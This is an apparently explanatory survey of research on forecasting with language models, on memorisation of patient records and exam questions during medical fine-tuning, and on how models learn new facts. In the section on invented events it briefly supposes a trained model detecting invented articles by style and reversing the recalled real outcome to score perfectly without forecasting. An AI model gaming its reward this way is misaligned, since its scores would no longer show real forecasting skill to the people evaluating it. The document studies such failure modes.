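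The choice of questions can also leak answers. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A developer collecting resolved questions in 2025 could include this one only because the answer was "no", since she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one widely used dataset had resolved early in this way. In another dataset, where a language model had written the questions from news reports, even weak classifiers answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly.

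Repeated training on the same question also encourages memorisation. Forecasters usually measure error with the Brier score, $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. If an event has a true probability of 0.7, forecasting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21 and forecasting 1 gives 0.30, so forecasting the true probability is better on average. But the event happens only once, so if the answer was "yes", every later epoch rewards the model for moving its forecast closer to 1.

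### One pass through 10,000 market questions

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, therefore showed their model each question only once. They took 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events and the price of a "yes" share serves as a probability. The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has 14 billion parameters. Training went as follows:

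1. For each question, they picked a random date between its opening and its scheduled close.
2. They put news headlines from before that date into the prompt.
3. The model wrote several answers, each with its reasoning and a probability.
4. Each answer earned a reward of minus its Brier score.
5. The model moved on to the next question in date order and never returned to an earlier one.

Turtel and colleagues report that further passes caused severe overfitting, because the model had by then learned the outcomes.

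All 1,265 test questions had forecast dates after the last training question was resolved. To avoid the Queen Elizabeth problem, Turtel and colleagues kept only test questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. They also used another model to find and remove questions whose headlines revealed later information.

On the test, the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.215 and the market price scored 0.151. The best version trained on the 10,000 questions scored 0.199, closing a quarter of that gap. Adding around 100,000 automatically generated questions and averaging seven runs lowered the score to 0.190. Memorised training outcomes cannot explain these gains directly, since none of them was the answer to a test question. But some of the improvement may have come from better formatting, because any answer without a readable probability counted as 0.25.

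Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, had much less success with resolved outcomes. Levy trained models of up to 14 billion parameters that could look up old versions of Wikipedia pages, and they ended up answering 50% to every question. This may be explained by another experiment, in which Levy tested three rewards on a small model using arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. When the model was rewarded for closeness to the correct answer, it got about 75% of the problems right. When it was instead rewarded for closeness to a random outcome, so that an answer of 60 was replaced by 100 with a probability of 60% and by 0 otherwise, it got about 65% right after 512 examples. That was slightly below the 67.5% it got when only the answer's format was rewarded. A few hundred single outcomes may therefore be too noisy to learn from.

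Levy then trained models on the current market prices of 512 unresolved questions. The smallest model's cross-entropy against those prices (lower means closer agreement) fell from 1.66 to 0.42, compared with 0.62 for the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model can't memorise the outcome of an event that hasn't happened, but this training only teaches it to agree with the market.

### Fifty thousand questions from the news

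Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, generated their own questions. Their dataset, OpenForesight, asks for short answers such as a name or a place. One question in this style asks for the name of the politician who will take over as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. They built the dataset in five steps:

1. They collected 248,321 articles from five news outlets, dated June 2023 to April 2025.
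2. One language model wrote up to three questions per article, about 745,000 in total.
3. A second model rejected 60% of them, mostly because the article did not clearly settle the answer, and then kept the best question from each article.
4. The second model rewrote questions that revealed their own answer. More than 40% of those selected contained it word for word.
5. Final filters removed numerical answers and events before 2024, which left 52,183 questions.

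Chandak and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with RL for five epochs, adding 2,000 yes-or-no questions to the training data. The prompts included up to five news extracts, all published at least a month before the event resolved. An answer given with confidence $q$ scored $1-(q-1)^2$ if it was right and $-q^2$ if it was wrong, and a right answer earned an extra point. The 302 test questions came from five other outlets and covered May to August 2025. Qwen3's weights came out in April, so its pretraining data could not have included these outcomes either.

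When Chandak and colleagues trained on 30,000 questions without the fourth step, rewriting, the model became worse at forecasting. It had probably learned to look for the answer in the question, which fails on clean test questions. Training helped when they included the rewriting step, and with all the filters, 10,000 questions worked as well as 30,000.

Training in date order made no notable difference compared with random order. This does not settle whether Paleka and colleagues were right about leakage between questions, because if these runs also lasted several epochs, the model had seen every outcome by the end of the first, and date order gave no protection after that. Repetition also seems to have done less damage here than in the Polymarket experiment, possibly because the reward for a yes-or-no question reveals the answer, while the reward for a wrong guess at a name reveals only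 that the guess was wrong.

### What carried over to new events

A later study, *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used training events that were too recent to have been in the model's pretraining data. It trained GLM-4.5-Air, released in July 2025, on 1,028 Polymarket events with forecast dates from August 2025 to February 2026. The test covered March to May 2026. The model did its own searches for evidence in a news archive and forecast each event on several dates, so it practised forecasting at different distances from the outcome.

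| Training | Test | Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 10,000 questions | 1,265 later market questions | Brier score | 0.215 | 0.199 |
| Chandak and colleagues, 20,000 open-ended questions | 207 news questions, July 2025 | Accuracy | 19.3% | 22.4% |
| Ye and colleagues, 1,028 events | 230 events, March–May 2026 | Accuracy | 41.6% | 50.5% |

The second row comes from a smaller run that Chandak and colleagues used to compare types of question. On their main test, they report that another model, Llama 3.1 8B, gained 25 percentage points. Llama started from a low level and, unlike Qwen3, had no earlier RL training in reasoning, so some of its gain may come from general practice at reasoning.

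All these models improved on events that came after their training questions, so they learned something that transfers, and part of that was how much confidence to express. In the smaller run, the average confidence-based score rose from −0.009 to 0.086. The untrained model could have made about half of this improvement without understanding events any better, by keeping its answers and always reporting its average accuracy, 19.3%, as its confidence. Its score would then have been $0.193^2 = 0.037$. Calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy) also improved on general-knowledge and science tests, which don't involve forecasting.

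Transfer between question types was weaker. Training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions barely changed the open-ended score, from −0.009 to 0.004, and training only on open-ended questions did not improve yes-or-no forecasts.

Ye and colleagues swapped the evidence that the trained and untrained models had gathered, and found that training had improved both the model's search for evidence and the probabilities it drew from that evidence.

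They also explain a common cause of overconfidence in this kind of training, the division of each answer's weight by the standard deviation of its group's rewards. Under their analysis, this division makes the model aim at a distorted probability:

$$\tilde q(k) \propto \frac{q(k)}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $q(k)$ is the probability of outcome $k$ given the evidence, and $\sigma_k$ is how much the model's scores vary when $k$ happens. Suppose the right forecast is 80% and the model's answers cluster around it. Small differences between answers change the Brier score four times as much after a "no" as after a "yes", so dividing by $\sigma_k$ makes the model learn less from a "no". Training then pushes the forecast towards about 94% instead of 80%. Turtel and colleagues saw this effect in practice, with 39.3% of forecasts below 10% or above 90% when they used the division and 7.9% when they didn't.

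### Invented events with reversed outcomes

These methods all need recent events. Lee and colleagues propose a way to use older ones that the model may remember, by mixing them with invented versions that end differently. Their example is the third launch of SpaceX's Starship rocket in March 2024, which they count as a success. The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a date at which the real and invented histories separate. The developer asks the model how likely success was at various past dates and picks one when the outcome was uncertain, say January 2024, with a 60% chance of success. These probabilities also guide which events to include, so that the invented endings do not distort how often things happen.
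2. Write news articles for the invented history in date order, such as a report of problems in an engine test. They should match real news in style and format.
3. Build the search results. The model sees real articles up to the separation date and invented ones after it, and has to forecast from a point between that date and the outcome.

A model that relies on memory now does badly. If the launch succeeds in 60% of the versions, always answering "certain success" gives an average Brier score of 0.40, while always answering 60% gives 0.24. Only a model that uses the articles to tell the versions apart can do better than 0.24.

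This could fail in at least two ways. A language model given the outcome its articles must support may write articles that reveal it too early. The trained model might also learn to recognise invented articles by their style. It could then recall the real outcome and reverse it, scoring perfectly without any forecasting. Lee and colleagues recommend checking the style and consistency of the articles, but they ran no experiments.

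As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of the full procedure. The closest work uses altered or artificial events for testing only. *SocietyBench* (2026) replaces names and shifts dates in real events. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) ask models to forecast computer simulations of cities, civilisations and epidemics. They run each simulation 1,000 times from the same point, which gives the probability of an outcome instead of a single result. That would also remove the noise that Levy encountered, but they leave training on simulations to future work.

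The 2025 proposal also suggests using comparisons to create new questions about old events, since models have often learned two facts without learning how they compare. It cites some support from a 2025 experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained a model on 7,000 pairs of research ideas to predict which idea in each pair would perform better. The model reached 77% accuracy on 1,500 pairs from after the training cutoff, while models without this training were close to chance. It is unknown whether such training helps with other kinds of forecast.

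### Making a model attend to the date

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore what it knows fails on forecasting questions, as it did on market facts. The gap between pretending not to know and really not knowing was larger for models optimised for reasoning, even though their written reasoning contained fewer explicit uses of the knowledge they were told to ignore. *TEMPO* (2026) uses RL to penalise models for citing any evidence dated after the question. This checks only the evidence a model states, so a remembered outcome may still influence the forecast without appearing in the text.

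Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Forecasting With LLMs*, from the University of Chicago, intervene inside the model without retraining it. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that translates the model's internal state into a long list of features, of which only a few are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept. Setting feature $j$ to a chosen value $\nu$ gives a new internal state:

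$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{steered}} = W_{\text{dec}}\big(\mathbf{z} + (\nu - z_j)\,\mathbf{e}_j\big) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $\mathbf{z}$ holds the feature values, $\mathbf{e}_j$ picks out feature $j$, and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ translate the list back into an internal state.

To find useful features, Merchant and Levy asked models about past prediction-market questions. When a model chose the market's favourite at the time, they took it as a sign of time awareness, and when it chose a surprise winner, as a sign of hindsight. They then looked for features that were more active in one case than the other, and strengthened or suppressed them on different tasks. One task was to name three companies that a given firm might buy, about a year before a real acquisition became public.

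Steering the model by strengthening its time-awareness features reduced its use of later knowledge. For example, it named Inmarsat as an acquisition target for Viasat in five of eight answers before steering and two of eight afterwards, and mentions of Activision Blizzard as a target for Microsoft fell from seven to three. Suppressing the hindsight features did not help, and steering did not reliably change answers to the original market questions. Very strong steering produced garbled text. Merchant and Levy kept only settings at which the model retained at least 90% of its scores on two general tests.

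A model can name the real target less often without forecasting better. In the Microsoft example, the steered model's reasoning still includes the Activision deal, with a wrong date and a statement that it was not yet known, and the model then leaves Activision out. A forecaster without hindsight might well have named Activision because of the rumours at the time, so leaving it out because the deal is known to have happened also uses hindsight. Merchant and Levy did not test whether steering improves forecasts of events after the cutoff.

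### What a later test period can rule out

The evidence for transfer depends on the test events being new to the model, and choosing later events does not guarantee this. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, examined the problem with 675 Phase 3 cancer trials. Four models, none fine-tuned for the task, predicted whether each trial would be completed or stopped early. Fezzi measured the AUC, the chance that a model gives a completed trial a higher probability of completion than a stopped one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

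The enrolment figure leaked the outcome because the public registry replaces planned enrolment with the number of patients who joined. For a stopped trial, that is the number who joined before it stopped. The ratio of actual to planned enrolment was typically 1.02 for completed trials and 0.47 for stopped ones. Predicting the outcome from that ratio alone gave an AUC of 0.755, compared with 0.455 from planned enrolment alone.

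Fezzi then removed the enrolment figure and checked whether the models recognised the trials. From the design alone, with no title or number, they often produced the trial's exact eight-digit registry number:

| Model | Trials identified exactly | AUC, main set | AUC, trials settled from December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 0.899 | 0.722 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 0.844 | 0.647 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 43% | 0.828 | 0.590 |
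| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 46% | 0.716 | 0.574 |

The relevant date for sorting trials is when the outcome could first have become known. Sorting the main set by when results were posted would have hidden the problem, because even the trials with results posted from 2025 on had finished before Claude's training cutoff, and Claude identified 66% of them exactly. Its AUC was 0.886 on those trials and 0.915 on trials with results posted by 2022, a small drop that could be mistaken for lasting skill.

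The last column uses 136 trials whose registry status became final after GPT-5.5's cutoff. GPT-5.5's remaining skill on these trials is unlikely to be recall, although 27 of them had effectively ended long before their status changed, with main completion dates before 2024. As with share prices, the fall in AUC does not prove that the model recalled the earlier trials' outcomes, because the later trials differed in kind and may have been harder to predict. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) adds that a model's legitimate knowledge of an event depends on how far the event lies from its cutoff, so accuracy can vary with that distance even without leakage.

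Comparing models with different training cutoffs helps separate these explanations. Claude's training data could have included the outcomes of 93 of the 136 trials, and GPT-5.5's could have included none. If memory explained Claude's lead, the lead should have been larger on those 93 trials than on the other 43. It was 0.010 on the 93 and 0.237 on the 43. This is evidence against memory, but only nine of the 43 trials had stopped early, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

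The same problem with dates affected OpenForesight's test. News outlets sometimes report an event long after it happened, so an article from June 2025 can describe something settled before the model's release. Chandak and colleagues used a model with web search to find the earliest date on which each answer was known. They then removed at least a fifth of their original 1,000 candidate questions, which would have looked new from the articles' dates alone.

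## Fine-tuning on medical records and exam questions

Before fine-tuning, a model may have learned from news coverage how a public event ended. Private hospital records should not appear in general pretraining data, so a model that reproduces one probably learned it during fine-tuning. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses such records to measure copying and diagnostic accuracy in the same models.

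The study used one record from each of 13,000 patients whom the Yale New Haven Health System admitted through its emergency department between 2014 and 2024. Each record contained the history of the present illness, its date and laboratory results, from which the models had to list the diagnoses. A random 10,000 records were used for training and the rest for validation and testing. The study used LoRA at rank 64 to fine-tune Llama 3 8B and Med-Llama-3, a version of Llama 3 8B with continued pretraining on medical text.

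Llama 3 put a correct diagnosis first for 48.6% of the test patients before fine-tuning and 54.8% afterwards. It had a correct diagnosis among its first three for 69.0% before and 71.4% after. At least 3.8 of the 6.2 percentage points gained in first place therefore came from moving a correct diagnosis up from second or third. The reordering could reflect better medical judgement, or familiarity with how this hospital orders its diagnoses.

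Memorising patients cannot directly explain the gain, because no test patient was in the training set. But the test patients came from the same hospital system and the same years as the training patients, so this was an in-distribution test and does not show whether the improvement would hold at another hospital.

### How much of the notes the models copied

To measure copying, Li, Qian and colleagues gave a model the beginning of a training record and let it write up to 500 tokens. They counted the record as copied if the output contained 30 consecutive tokens of the original. The table gives the percentage of records copied:

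| Prompt length in tokens | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Med-Llama-3, before | Med-Llama-3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00 | 2.29 | 0.00 | 4.63 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 3.89 | 0.06 | 7.53 |
| 200 | 0.69 | 17.26 | 1.03 | 22.27 |
| 300 | 4.17 | 23.82 | 5.18 | 25.88 |
| 500 | 7.24 | 28.17 | 8.82 | 30.52 |

With long prompts, even the untuned models were counted as copying 7% to 9% of records they had not been trained on. Hospital notes are full of standard phrases and repeated passages, and a longer prompt contains more of them for the model to continue.

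Subtracting the untuned rate still leaves about 21 points for Llama 3 at 500 tokens, but this probably overstates its memory of individual patients. Training on 10,000 notes from one hospital also teaches the model the hospital's standard wording, which it could reproduce for a new patient. Prompting the fine-tuned models with the test patients' notes would help separate memory of patients from knowledge of standard wording, much like Cooper and colleagues' comparison with unseen Wikipedia passages, but the main results don't include this control. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2025) proposes tests meant to make the same distinction for models trained on structured patient records.

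Similar notes can also strengthen a model's memory of a particular passage. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) found in *The mosaic memory of large language models* that a near-copy of a text can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation of that text as an exact copy does. Removing only exact duplicates from hospital data would therefore leave much of the repetition in place.

Some of the copied text was sensitive. In 10,000 outputs from the fine-tuned Llama 3, Li, Qian and colleagues confirmed 3,192 items of protected health information, including 2,212 dates or ages and 901 names. A model can sometimes guess an age from the rest of the note, and a doctor's name may recur in hundreds of records, so the total doesn't show how many patients could be identified. But a manual review of 200 outputs found 30 such items that the automatic detector missed, along with 98 other sensitive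 details, such as family relationships and histories of substance use.

### Ten epochs of Med-Llama-3

Li, Qian and colleagues also saved Med-Llama-3 after each of ten epochs. Copying had already risen substantially by epoch 3 or 4. Validation loss kept falling until epoch 7, when diagnostic accuracy on the test patients peaked and the copying rate was 7.53%. By epoch 10, accuracy had fallen and copying had reached 11.61%.

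For several epochs, the model's copying and diagnostic accuracy both increased. Stopping training at the first sharp rise in copying would have left it somewhat less accurate.

These results don't show that memorising the notes improved the diagnoses. The copied passages include patients' histories, which were part of the input, so the model was probably trained to predict the whole record and not just the list of diagnoses. It could then have learned the wording of the notes and the link between symptoms and diagnoses at the same time, without either helping the other. A second run that left the input tokens out of the loss, as is usual in SFT, would have tested this. If accuracy had still peaked at about the same level with much less copying, that would have indicated that the memorised wording was a by-product.

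The model increasingly repeated its training notes, but copying a note is different from outcome recall, which here would mean remembering a patient's diagnoses instead of inferring them from the symptoms. The gap in diagnostic accuracy between training and test patients would be a more direct measure of recall, since Feldman showed that this gap equals the average counterfactual memorisation. The main results give accuracy only for the test patients, so we don't know how far the model had memorised the diagnoses.

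### Useful, useless and harmful memories

Li, Qian and colleagues sort memorised content into three types by its effect. Beneficial content is medical knowledge such as guidelines and drug information. Uninformative content is standard text such as disclaimers, and harmful content is patient details and material specific to one dataset.

For the first two types, they examined 800 passages of 50 tokens that Meditron-7B, a medical version of Llama 2, had reproduced from its continued pretraining data. Of these, 185 were about drugs, patient care or biomedical concepts, and 192 were copies of one disclaimer from the medical website WikiDoc. A single copying rate can therefore include both valuable facts and text of no medical use.

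The three types describe what a model has stored, not whether the model can use it. A model that recites a drug's dosing instructions word for word may still choose the wrong drug for a patient.

### Regenerating a deleted exam option

Exam questions need a different test, because an answer option is often only a few words long and a 30-token match cannot detect whether the model has memorised it. Li, Qian and colleagues took four-option questions from the training sets of MedQA (US medical licensing exams) and MedMCQA (Indian medical exams). They deleted one option at random, showed the model the question and the other three options, and asked it to write a fourth. An exact match with the deleted option counted as regeneration.

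The reasoning behind the test is that a model can use medical knowledge to identify the right answer, but can rarely use it to work out which wrong answers an examiner chose. On MedMCQA, the fine-tuned Med-Llama-3 reproduced 30 consecutive tokens for only 0.19% of questions, but regenerated the deleted option for 18.10%.

Models without this fine-tuning also regenerated many options, however. The table compares each fine-tuned model with an untuned one, which for the two medical models is the chat version of the general model they were built on. All figures are percentages:

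| Fine-tuned model | MedQA, untuned | MedQA, fine-tuned | MedMCQA, untuned | MedMCQA, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6.45 | 9.35 | 14.22 | 20.99 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 14.15 | 18.76 | 11.27 | 16.50 |
| Meditron-7B | 5.30 | 7.30 | 12.44 | 13.70 |
| Med-Llama-3-8B | 6.45 | 15.02 | 14.22 | 18.10 |

Fine-tuning added between 1 and 9 points, so most of the regeneration on MedMCQA would have happened without it. The developers of the untuned models have not released their pretraining data, so the models may have already seen the questions. The first LLaMA model, whose training data are public and do not include these questions, scored only 2.80% on MedQA and 6.04% on MedMCQA. But it is also older and weaker, and a stronger model may be better at guessing what an examiner would write.

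Because the deleted option is chosen at random, it is the correct answer in about a quarter of cases, and a model can supply it by solving the question. Fine-tuning made the models better at solving such questions. Meditron-7B's accuracy on unseen MedQA questions rose from 27.02%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, to 47.13%. Some of the extra regeneration may therefore reflect better medical knowledge. Deleting only wrong options, and repeating the test on unseen questions, would measure memorisation more cleanly.

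### Medical models on unfamiliar clinical tasks

An early warning that exam scores might not carry over came from Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*. They compared medical models with general models from the same families on material chosen to lie outside the medical models' training data. One test used 347 multiple-choice case questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*:

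| Medical model | Accuracy | General model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 30.0% | Llama 3 8B | 64.3% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 74.1% | Llama 3 70B | 74.6% |
| BioMistral-7B | 37.2% | Mistral 7B | 46.4% |
| JSL-MedMNX-7B | 46.7% | Mistral 7B | 46.4% |
| Meditron-7B | 4.9% | Llama 2 7B | 26.8% |
| Med42-70B | 56.5% | Llama 2 70B | 43.5% |

The large declines relative to the general model suggest that fine-tuning damaged abilities the model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If the model had only memorised its training answers, it should have performed about as well on new cases as it did before.

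Some of the failures support this. Meditron-7B did not produce comprehensible answers until Dorfner and colleagues changed the order of the prompt, and its score of 4.9% is far lower than guessing on every question would give. OpenBioLLM-70B matched Llama 3 70B on the journal cases but did much worse at summarising patients' current problems. Its summaries scored 12.1 for overlap with the reference summaries, against 25.4 for Llama 3 70B. It had kept its medical knowledge but lost either the ability to summarise or the tendency to write in the expected form.

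Even so, the comparison cannot separate forgetting from other explanations. The general models were chat versions, which their developers had trained to follow instructions. A medical model that started from the plain pretrained version may never have had the ability it appears to have lost.

Dorfner and colleagues suggest that continued pretraining does more damage than SFT alone, though they don't think their data is enough to settle the question. Their own case results are evidence against the idea, because OpenBioLLM-8B, which they class as trained only with SFT, fell furthest behind.

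Forgetting and memorisation can also occur in the same model. When Li, Qian and colleagues tested the released version of PMC-LLaMA-13B, a medical model fine-tuned on exam questions, it copied 30-token passages from 18.20% of the MedQA questions. It also repeated itself, invented content and often failed to follow other instructions. When they fine-tuned the model again themselves, the copying rate was only 3.00%. They suspect the original developers trained the released version for too long.

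A model can lose a skill such as following instructions during fine-tuning and still keep much of the text it memorised earlier. After Meditron-7B was fine-tuned on exam questions, it could reproduce between 59% and 93% of the 50-token passages it had memorised in continued pretraining, depending on the source and the prompt length.

In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, more recent medical models did not outperform general-purpose models, although one of them, MedGemma-27B, often ranked second.

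### From exams to hospital decisions

Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, tested 13 medical models and the general models they were built on, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They used eight existing question sets, mostly exam-style, and a new benchmark, MR-Bench, based on 1,000 admissions in MIMIC-IV, a collection of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. In MR-Bench, a model must either fill in missing medications or choose the procedures a patient needs. Each question has eight options, and several may be correct. Many of the wrong medications interact dangerously with the right ones.

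The two kinds of test sometimes gave opposite results. MedGemma-4B scored 17% higher than its base model, Gemma 3 4B, on the existing question sets, but 27% lower on MR-Bench. The model m1-7B scored 10% higher and 3% lower. (These are relative changes, as are those below.)

Most of MedGemma's decline came from choosing procedures, where its accuracy fell from 50.4% to 32.4%, compared with a fall from 23.7% to 21.4% on medications. Memorising exam questions could explain why its exam gains did not carry over, but not why it became worse than its base model at reading a hospital record. It may have lost some ability to handle questions with several correct answers, or learned exam habits that are unhelpful here, such as looking for a single best answer. Separating these explanations would require testing the models on the same patients with a simpler answer format.

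The nine medical models built on Llama did much better, scoring 23% to 52% higher than their base models on MR-Bench. Fine-tuning on medical data can therefore improve performance on hospital records as well as on exams. But the Llama base models scored low, at 28.5% and 29.9%, and only three of the nine fine-tuned models scored higher than untuned Qwen 2.5 7B, which reached 40.4%.

HuatuoGPT-o1 applied the same training method to Llama and Qwen models. The Llama version scored 31% higher than its base model and the Qwen version 1.5% higher than its own, though the Qwen version still had the higher score of the two. Some of Llama's gain may therefore have come from learning general skills that Qwen already had, rather than medical patterns.

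A model's improvement on exams did not reliably predict its improvement on hospital records. Across the nine Llama models, the correlation between the two improvements was only about 0.2.

Ren and colleagues drew MR-Bench's admissions from four periods to test whether models cope with changes in medical practice. But their reported scores combine the periods, so readers cannot tell whether accuracy fell in later years. MR-Bench also differs from the exams in task, answer format and writing style, so a lower score on it shows a failure to transfer but not which difference caused it.

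### Changing a patient's vital signs

Changing one fact in a record and nothing else avoids this problem. In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) did this for 1,001 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV, changing one vital sign or demographic detail at a time. For example, they raised a heart rate from a normal 89 beats per minute to a high 120. Eight models then predicted whether the patient would die and which of four ranges the length of stay would fall into. Two were medical models, Meditron3-Phi4-14B and OpenBioLLM-70B.

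To measure the reaction, they compared the model's probabilities for each outcome before and after the edit, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_{y} p_{\text{edited}}(y)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{edited}}(y)}{p_{\text{original}}(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the probabilities don't change. If a model gives each of the four lengths of stay a probability of 25% before the edit, and 15%, 20%, 30% and 35% after it, from shortest to longest, the divergence is about 0.05.

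On real admission notes, both medical models had an average divergence of 0.00 for length of stay, to two decimal places. Medical training did not create this insensitivity, because Phi-4, the general model behind Meditron3, and two other general models also scored 0.00. The limited reaction may even be reasonable rather than a failure to use the evidence, since a full note contains the patient's history, medications and examination results, and one vital sign may add little.

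A difference appeared when Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues replaced the notes with short templates containing only the demographic details and vital signs:

| Model | Average divergence | Changes in the expected direction | Changes of predicted range | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.62 | 89.5% | 36.9% | 23% |
| Meditron3-Phi4-14B | 0.13 | 91.2% | 38.1% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.23 | 88.3% | 32.9% | 26% |
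| OpenBioLLM-70B | 0.02 | 81.5% | 19.0% | 25% |

Meditron3's probabilities moved much less than Phi-4's, but they moved in the expected direction just as often, and its predicted range changed about as often. Meditron3 had kept the link between worse vital signs and a longer stay. Its divergence may be smaller only because its predictions were less confident, since the same edit produces a larger divergence in a model that gives extreme probabilities. OpenBioLLM-70B changed its prediction less often than Llama 3.3 70B, but it was built on the earlier Llama 3, so medical training may not be the reason.

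Larger changes in the predictions were not better either. All four models predicted the length of stay about as well as guessing, which would be right 25% of the time. Nobody knows how long patients with the edited details would have stayed, so the test can check whether a prediction moved in the right direction but not whether it moved by the right amount.

Models with no medical fine-tuning can also have low sensitivity to edited measurements. In *CLIR-BENCH*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered the measurement that determined the answer to questions about intensive-care patients. General models and models built for time series correctly switched their answers in less than 1.2% of cases on average. Many of these models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing even on the original questions, so they probably could not find the relevant measurement.

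To test whether a model is recalling patients' outcomes, researchers would need to edit the records of patients in its fine-tuning data and make the same edits to the records of new patients. Memory would be the likely reason for an unchanged diagnosis only if the model kept its original diagnosis more often for the training patients than for the new ones.

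## Teaching a model new facts

Researchers can rarely be sure which share prices or exam questions a model was trained on before fine-tuning. Invented facts remove this uncertainty. If a researcher makes up a film director and the title of her film, the model can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning data.

The model has to memorise such a pair, as it would a telephone number, but its use of the fact can transfer to new questions. A model may repeat the training sentence correctly yet fail when a question is worded differently, reverses the pair or requires a second fact.

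### Facts that work in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented celebrities such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For one set of 30 celebrities, the name always came before the description. For another, the description always came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept its order. The test questions used new wordings and ran in both directions:

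| Order in training | Accuracy, same order | Accuracy, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

Training can make a correct answer more probable without making the model produce it, so Berglund and colleagues also measured the probability of the correct name. After training on sentences with the name first, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one when prompted with the description. Changing the training settings, using Llama models and enlarging the dataset did not help, nor did adding a third set of celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, which could have taught the model that such facts are reversible. Yet models easily answer the reversed question when the original sentence is in the prompt.

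The training loss may explain this. In "Daphne Barrington is the director of...", the model learns to predict the description from the name. It has to predict the name before it has seen the description, so the loss doesn't train it to predict the name from the description. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in text, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on every text twice, the second time with the words in reverse order but names kept intact. These models did far better on reversals than standard models trained with the same amount of computation.

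A similar gap appears with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave Berglund and colleagues 1,573 parent-child pairs that it had answered correctly. When they named the parent and asked for the child, its accuracy on those pairs fell from 100% to 33%. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data, and GPT-4 may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals.

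### How unfamiliar facts damage familiar ones

The reversal curse limits how a model can use a new fact. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied how learning new facts affects those a model has already learned, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used real facts, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation, because they were concerned that invented ones might affect the model differently. They therefore had to find out which facts their model, PaLM 2-S, had already learned.

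The researchers put each question to the model after ten different sets of worked examples, each time recording its most probable answer and 16 random samples. If none of the 170 answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown, which applied to 36% of the facts. They divided the rest into three groups by how often the most probable answer was right. It was always right for 24% of all facts, sometimes right for 23%, and never right for 17%, though at least one random sample was.

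Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When accuracy on the validation questions peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples from the training data made almost no difference to accuracy at that point. By epoch 50 the model had learned all the examples, and the datasets with more unknown facts had lowered its accuracy more.

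The effect is clearest when all the training facts come from one category. The table gives accuracy on test facts, none of which were in the training data, in per cent:

| Model's answers to the training facts before fine-tuning | All test facts, best epoch | All test facts, epoch 50 | Well-known test facts, best epoch | Well-known test facts, epoch 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
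| Sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Never right | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

Training for 50 epochs on familiar facts did little harm, so long training alone did not cause the damage. Facts that the model sometimes got right were better training data than the most familiar ones. Training on them made the model better at similar facts in the test, without making it noticeably worse at the well-known ones.

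A regression across all the mixtures and epochs summarised the relation:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

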